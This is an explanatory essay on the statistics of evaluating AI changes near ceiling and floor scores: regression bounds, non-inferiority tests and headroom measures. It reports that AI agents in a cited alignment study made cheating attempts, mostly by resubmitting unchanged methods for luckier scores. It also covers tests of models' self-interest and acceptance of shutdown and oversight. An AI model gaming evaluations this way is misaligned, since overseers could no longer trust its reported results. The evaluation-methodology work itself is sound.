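The baseline must fail at least six tasks before any improvement can be significant. If it fails exactly six, the changed version has to fix all of them and break nothing. Most changes need more baseline failures than that. If a change fixes each failed task with a probability of one half and causes no regressions, the baseline has to fail 15 tasks for the test to reach 80% power.

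When the baseline passes all 48 tasks, a second version can't show any gains, but it can show up to 48 regressions, and six are enough for significance. Perfect scores also tend to include some luck. A baseline with a 98% chance of passing each task passes all 48 about 38% of the time. After a perfect run, an identical second version would have a 62% chance of showing at least one regression.

Some models already answer almost every question correctly on short tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes a model that answered all 77 questions of an official US law-school admission test correctly with minimal prompting, so no change to the prompt could raise its score.

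The opposite problem, a floor effect, occurs when the baseline fails every task. The changed version can then only tie or improve, so the experiment can't detect harm. In the security comparison, the stock Gemma models that solved none of the ordinary coding tasks could not score any lower on them.

### Why the usual interval shrinks to nothing

If both versions pass all 48 tasks, the normal 95% interval has zero width, as it does whenever the versions agree on every task. The bootstrap interval also has zero width, because resampling 48 differences of zero always gives 48 zeros. The same would happen if both versions passed all of only five tasks, so five tasks would look as conclusive as 48.

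Intervals for a single score are also unreliable near 100%. For a baseline that passes 46 of 48 tasks, the normal interval runs from 90.2% to an impossible 101.5%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. For a baseline that passes all 48, the lower limit is 92.6% with the Wilson interval and 92.7% with the Bayesian one.

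A proof in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning under safety limits, shows why the interval must have a positive width even when the observed variance is zero. A process that occasionally causes harm can produce the same run of harmless results as one that never does, so any rule that declares a process safe after such a run will sometimes be wrong. The interval needs that width to keep the error rate below a chosen level.

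### How much harm a clean result leaves possible

The same reasoning gives the width. Let r be the true regression rate, the chance that a new task of this kind is a regression. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no regressions in n tasks is (1 − r)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A developer who sees no regressions on 48 tasks can say with 95% confidence that the regression rate is at most 6.1%, or about one in 16. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of tasks, gives nearly the same answer, 6.3%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that zero observed events don't imply zero risk.

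Putting all 144 pairs of runs into the formula gives an upper bound of 2.1%, which is too low for a claim about new tasks because three runs of one task aren't independent. The correction for related runs can't fix this, since a result with no regressions contains no information about their intraclass correlation. The 2.1% bound is valid only for a fixed-task claim, about new answers to the same 48 tasks. For new tasks, the three seeds support the slightly stronger claim that at most 6.1% of tasks would show a regression in any of three pairs of runs.

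*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) handles a similar choice well. Its evaluation method made no false detections on 20 components in a condition where any detection would have been an error. The upper limit on the false detection rate is 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance the researchers set beforehand. Counting each component separately under different operating conditions gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats this figure as descriptive and bases its verdict on the 20 components.

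A bound of 5% requires at least 59 tasks with no regressions, and a bound of 1% requires at least 299. Even a good system can easily have a regression among that many tasks. A system with a true regression rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of showing no regressions in 59 tasks. Testing 124 tasks and allowing up to two regressions also gives a 5% bound, and the same system would pass that test 87% of the time.

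Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same formula to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs. Kaur also points out that a clean result on test prompts sets no limit on harm in actual use unless there is some reason to think the prompts resemble actual use. Likewise, the 6.1% bound applies only to tasks that resemble the 48.

### Testing for no harm

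If the baseline passes all 48 tasks and the changed version passes 43, the exact p-value is 0.063. A developer could truthfully report no statistically significant loss after a fall of 10.4 points.

In *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state, six of 72 cases failed a safety check when the models followed an added policy, compared with one of 72 without it. The p-value was 0.116, but the 95% interval for the increase ran from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points. The paper claimed neither that the policy was harmful nor that it was safe.

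To support a claim of no serious harm, the developer needs a non-inferiority test, which makes harm the starting assumption:

1. Before the run, choose a margin, the smallest loss that would be unacceptable.
2. Take as the null hypothesis that the changed version is worse by at least that margin.
3. Calculate a 90% interval for the changed version's pass rate minus the baseline's. Its lower end is a one-sided 95% limit.
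4. Reject the null hypothesis if the lower end is above minus the margin.

With a five-point margin, an interval from −4 to 9 passes, but one from −7 to 6 fails because it extends below −5. An equivalence test also checks the upper end, so the whole interval must lie between minus and plus the margin. Yuan used this procedure, called two one-sided tests, to measure the losses from preference training. Near the ceiling, an exact bound should replace the normal interval. When every baseline run passes, the loss equals the regression rate, so 48 tasks with no regressions can pass a test with a 7-point margin but not one with a 5-point margin.

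Failing the test doesn't prove harm, because the result may be inconclusive, which is the third verdict in AgentAssay. More data can settle some of these cases. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of error guarantees in decision models, reran its undetermined cases with five times as many draws.

The number of tasks needed for a non-inferiority test with 80% power, if the true difference is zero, is

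n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × q / m²,

where q is the share of discordant tasks and m is the margin. If 10% of tasks are discordant, a five-point margin requires 248 tasks, and 48 tasks are enough only for a margin of about 11 points. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives this formula for equivalence tests, but 80% is the chance of passing on one side. The chance of passing on both sides is only about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores the 80% and raises the requirement to 343 tasks.

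### Choosing the margin

Whether two conditions count as equivalent can depend on the margin. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, three of 15 pairs of conditions were equivalent with a margin of five points, and all 15 were with a margin of ten.

A developer should set the margin by how much harm a loss would do. If the alignment change prevents serious harm, a developer might accept losing three of every 100 minor coding tasks, but not three of every 100 tasks that protect users' files. Choosing 11 points because 48 tasks are enough to test it ignores that harm. Rules of thumb based on the spread of scores are little better. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) defends a margin of 0.25 points on a five-point rating scale as stricter than half a standard deviation (0.44 points). That comparison doesn't establish whether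 listeners would care about a quarter of a point.

The margin must also be smaller than the effect the test is meant to rule out. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used five points as both its margin and its threshold for a meaningful effect. The paper acknowledged that the two conditions could be equivalent by this test and still differ by that much. It called the result suggestive, partly because the comparison used three runs per condition with no task-by-task pairing.

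Few published equivalence claims state a margin. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

### Measuring the share of headroom closed

A five-point gain means something different when the baseline passes 50% of tasks than when it passes 95%. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic, account for this by dividing the gain by the room that was available:

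headroom closed = (new score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score).

The share of headroom closed is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for no change and negative for a loss. In the constructed example, the baseline fails 33 runs and the changed version passes a net 12 more, so it closes 36% of the headroom.

If the baseline passes 46 of 48 tasks, fixing one of the two failures closes 50% of the headroom, and breaking one passing task gives −50%. If it passes 24, fixing one failure closes about 4%. If it passes all 48, the percentage is undefined because there is no headroom. "Closed half the safety headroom" could therefore mean fixing one task or twelve, and readers need the counts to know which.

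In the Anthropic study, AI agents tried to correct ten alignment failures, such as deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks, in small open models. The agents proposed between 44 and 221 training methods for each failure. The researchers ranked the methods by the geometric mean of the headroom closed on three to five benchmarks. The best method closed 96% of the headroom for reward hacking and 26% for sycophancy.

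The geometric mean multiplies the shares together, so a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero overall. This stops an agent from scoring well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest, but it would make a saturated benchmark very influential. If a method closed 60% of the headroom on two benchmarks and the baseline failed only two tasks on the third, fixing one of those tasks would raise the overall score from zero to 56%.

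The researchers mostly avoided this problem by excluding benchmarks with a baseline score above 90%. They also required at least 25 test items and a baseline above 5%, since a model near zero may lack the ability that the test requires. Under these rules, a 48-task benchmark would be excluded if the baseline passed 46 tasks but included if it passed 43, in which case fixing one of the five failures would close 20% of the headroom. The benchmarks they used averaged about 200 items, and at that size, with a baseline just under 90%, one item is about 5% of the headroom.

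With that many failures, the measure is a useful estimate of the net share that a method removed. Halving a failure rate can be valuable even when the rate is already low. But dividing by the headroom magnifies noise as well as real gains, and ranking many methods favors those that got lucky. The researchers acknowledge that this biases their best scores upward. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts they identified, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Stronger evidence comes from benchmarks that the agents never saw, where the top-ranked method beat the baseline for all ten failures.

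The study also shows that, without a non-inferiority test, a method can pass even when benchmark scores fall by several points. It rejected a method for loss of ability only if the trained model's 95% interval on a benchmark lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, scores had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points for that to happen. All ten reported methods passed, although scores on an instruction-following test fell for every one of them, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five. The researchers say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

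### An instrument for detecting drift

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) shows how to establish what a test can detect before relying on a clean result. It looks for changes in a model's disposition, meaning stable tendencies such as accepting shutdown. It tests self-interest and acceptance of oversight with 30 questions each, in six wordings, and adds 35 harmful requests. An AI classifier labels each answer as aligned or not. The study computes intervals by resampling whole questions.

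Kaplan first compared each model version with itself by having it answer every question twice, so the true difference was zero. On self-interest, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, as expected by chance.

The next step was a positive control, a version with a known change that the test should detect. Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, the aligned rate on self-interest was 96.6% after training on correct answers and 84.5% after the same training on entirely harmful ones. The test could detect a fall of about three points for this model because answers vary little when the rate is near 100%, but it could hardly detect an improvement.

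Kaplan reports each null result as a bound. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, the model's aligned rate with reasoning on stayed within three points of the comparison model's. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points lower than its comparison model. The bound was correct with reasoning on but would have been badly misleading if applied to the model with reasoning off. Reasoning raised the scores of all versions, leaving less room for differences, but Kaplan argues that this ceiling effect can't explain a 30-point gap.

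The drift study lists as a limitation that it did not set its bounds in advance. An earlier study, Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), fixed a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale before testing cheaper ways to run a model. It also included a faster method of generating text that in theory leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, so any measured difference would point to a fault in the experiment. This check exposed two faults during development. The positive controls showed losses in the expected direction, but about twice as large as predicted.

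### Restoring room to measure

Graded scores can reveal differences in quality between programs that pass the same check, but only if the grades vary among passing answers. In the drift study, an AI judge rated answers from 1 to 7 and gave 97% of the comparison model's answers a 7. For coding tasks, the time taken or the number of unnecessary edits might leave more room for differences, but these measures are useful only if users care about them.

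More runs of the same tasks can show that the baseline is less reliable than it looks. A baseline that passes a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all of three runs, but only a 35% chance of passing all of ten. More tasks of the same kind tighten the bound on regressions, but if the baseline passes nearly all of them, it takes a great many to find enough failures to show an improvement.

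A positive control shows how strong the evidence from a clean result is, though it doesn't create headroom. Suppose a harmless change causes regressions on 1% of tasks and so shows none on 48 tasks 62% of the time. A damaging change that causes regressions on 10% of tasks would show none only 0.6% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against that kind of damage. If the damaging change affects only 2% of tasks, it would show none 38% of the time, and a clean result is weak evidence. Developers can estimate these rates by running a deliberately damaged version on the same tasks. Kaur makes a similar argument for safety tests, where evaluators need to know how often their method succeeds against a model known to be unsafe.

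Using harder tasks is the most direct way to make improvements visible, but difficulty depends on the system. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used one Qwen model to adjust the difficulty of some puzzles. That model solved 55% of the medium English cipher puzzles, while a DeepSeek model solved 91%. A developer therefore has to check the difficulty against the baseline, and one tempting way is to keep the tasks that the baseline fails.

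Suppose the developer runs 480 candidate tasks once. The baseline never solves 24 of them and has a 95% chance of solving each of the others, so it will fail about 47. If the developer uses those 47 as the new test, the baseline starts at zero, but an unchanged copy would pass about 22 on the next run. The apparent improvement comes entirely from selecting tasks on which the baseline was unlucky.

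Rerunning the baseline and using only the new results removes this error but leaves another. Two equally good models might each fail a different 10% of tasks every time, so the second would pass every task that the first fails. An alignment change can similarly shift which tasks a model fails without making it better overall, and the shift would look like pure gain on a test made only of the baseline's failures.

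Kaplan's drift study faced a related problem. A preliminary run covered seven dimensions of behaviour, and Kaplan kept the two with the clearest shifts. Kaplan then wrote new questions for both, and the estimated fall in self-interest scores shrank from about 18 points to 12. Chance could explain the difference, since the first estimate's interval ran from about 7 to 30 points, but choosing the dimensions with the clearest shifts would also inflate the first estimate.

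A developer can choose harder tasks without using the baseline's results, for example by how many steps each task requires or how often an older, unrelated model fails it. The original 48 tasks should stay in the evaluation as a separate set, because tasks that the baseline reliably passes are the ones that can reveal a regression.
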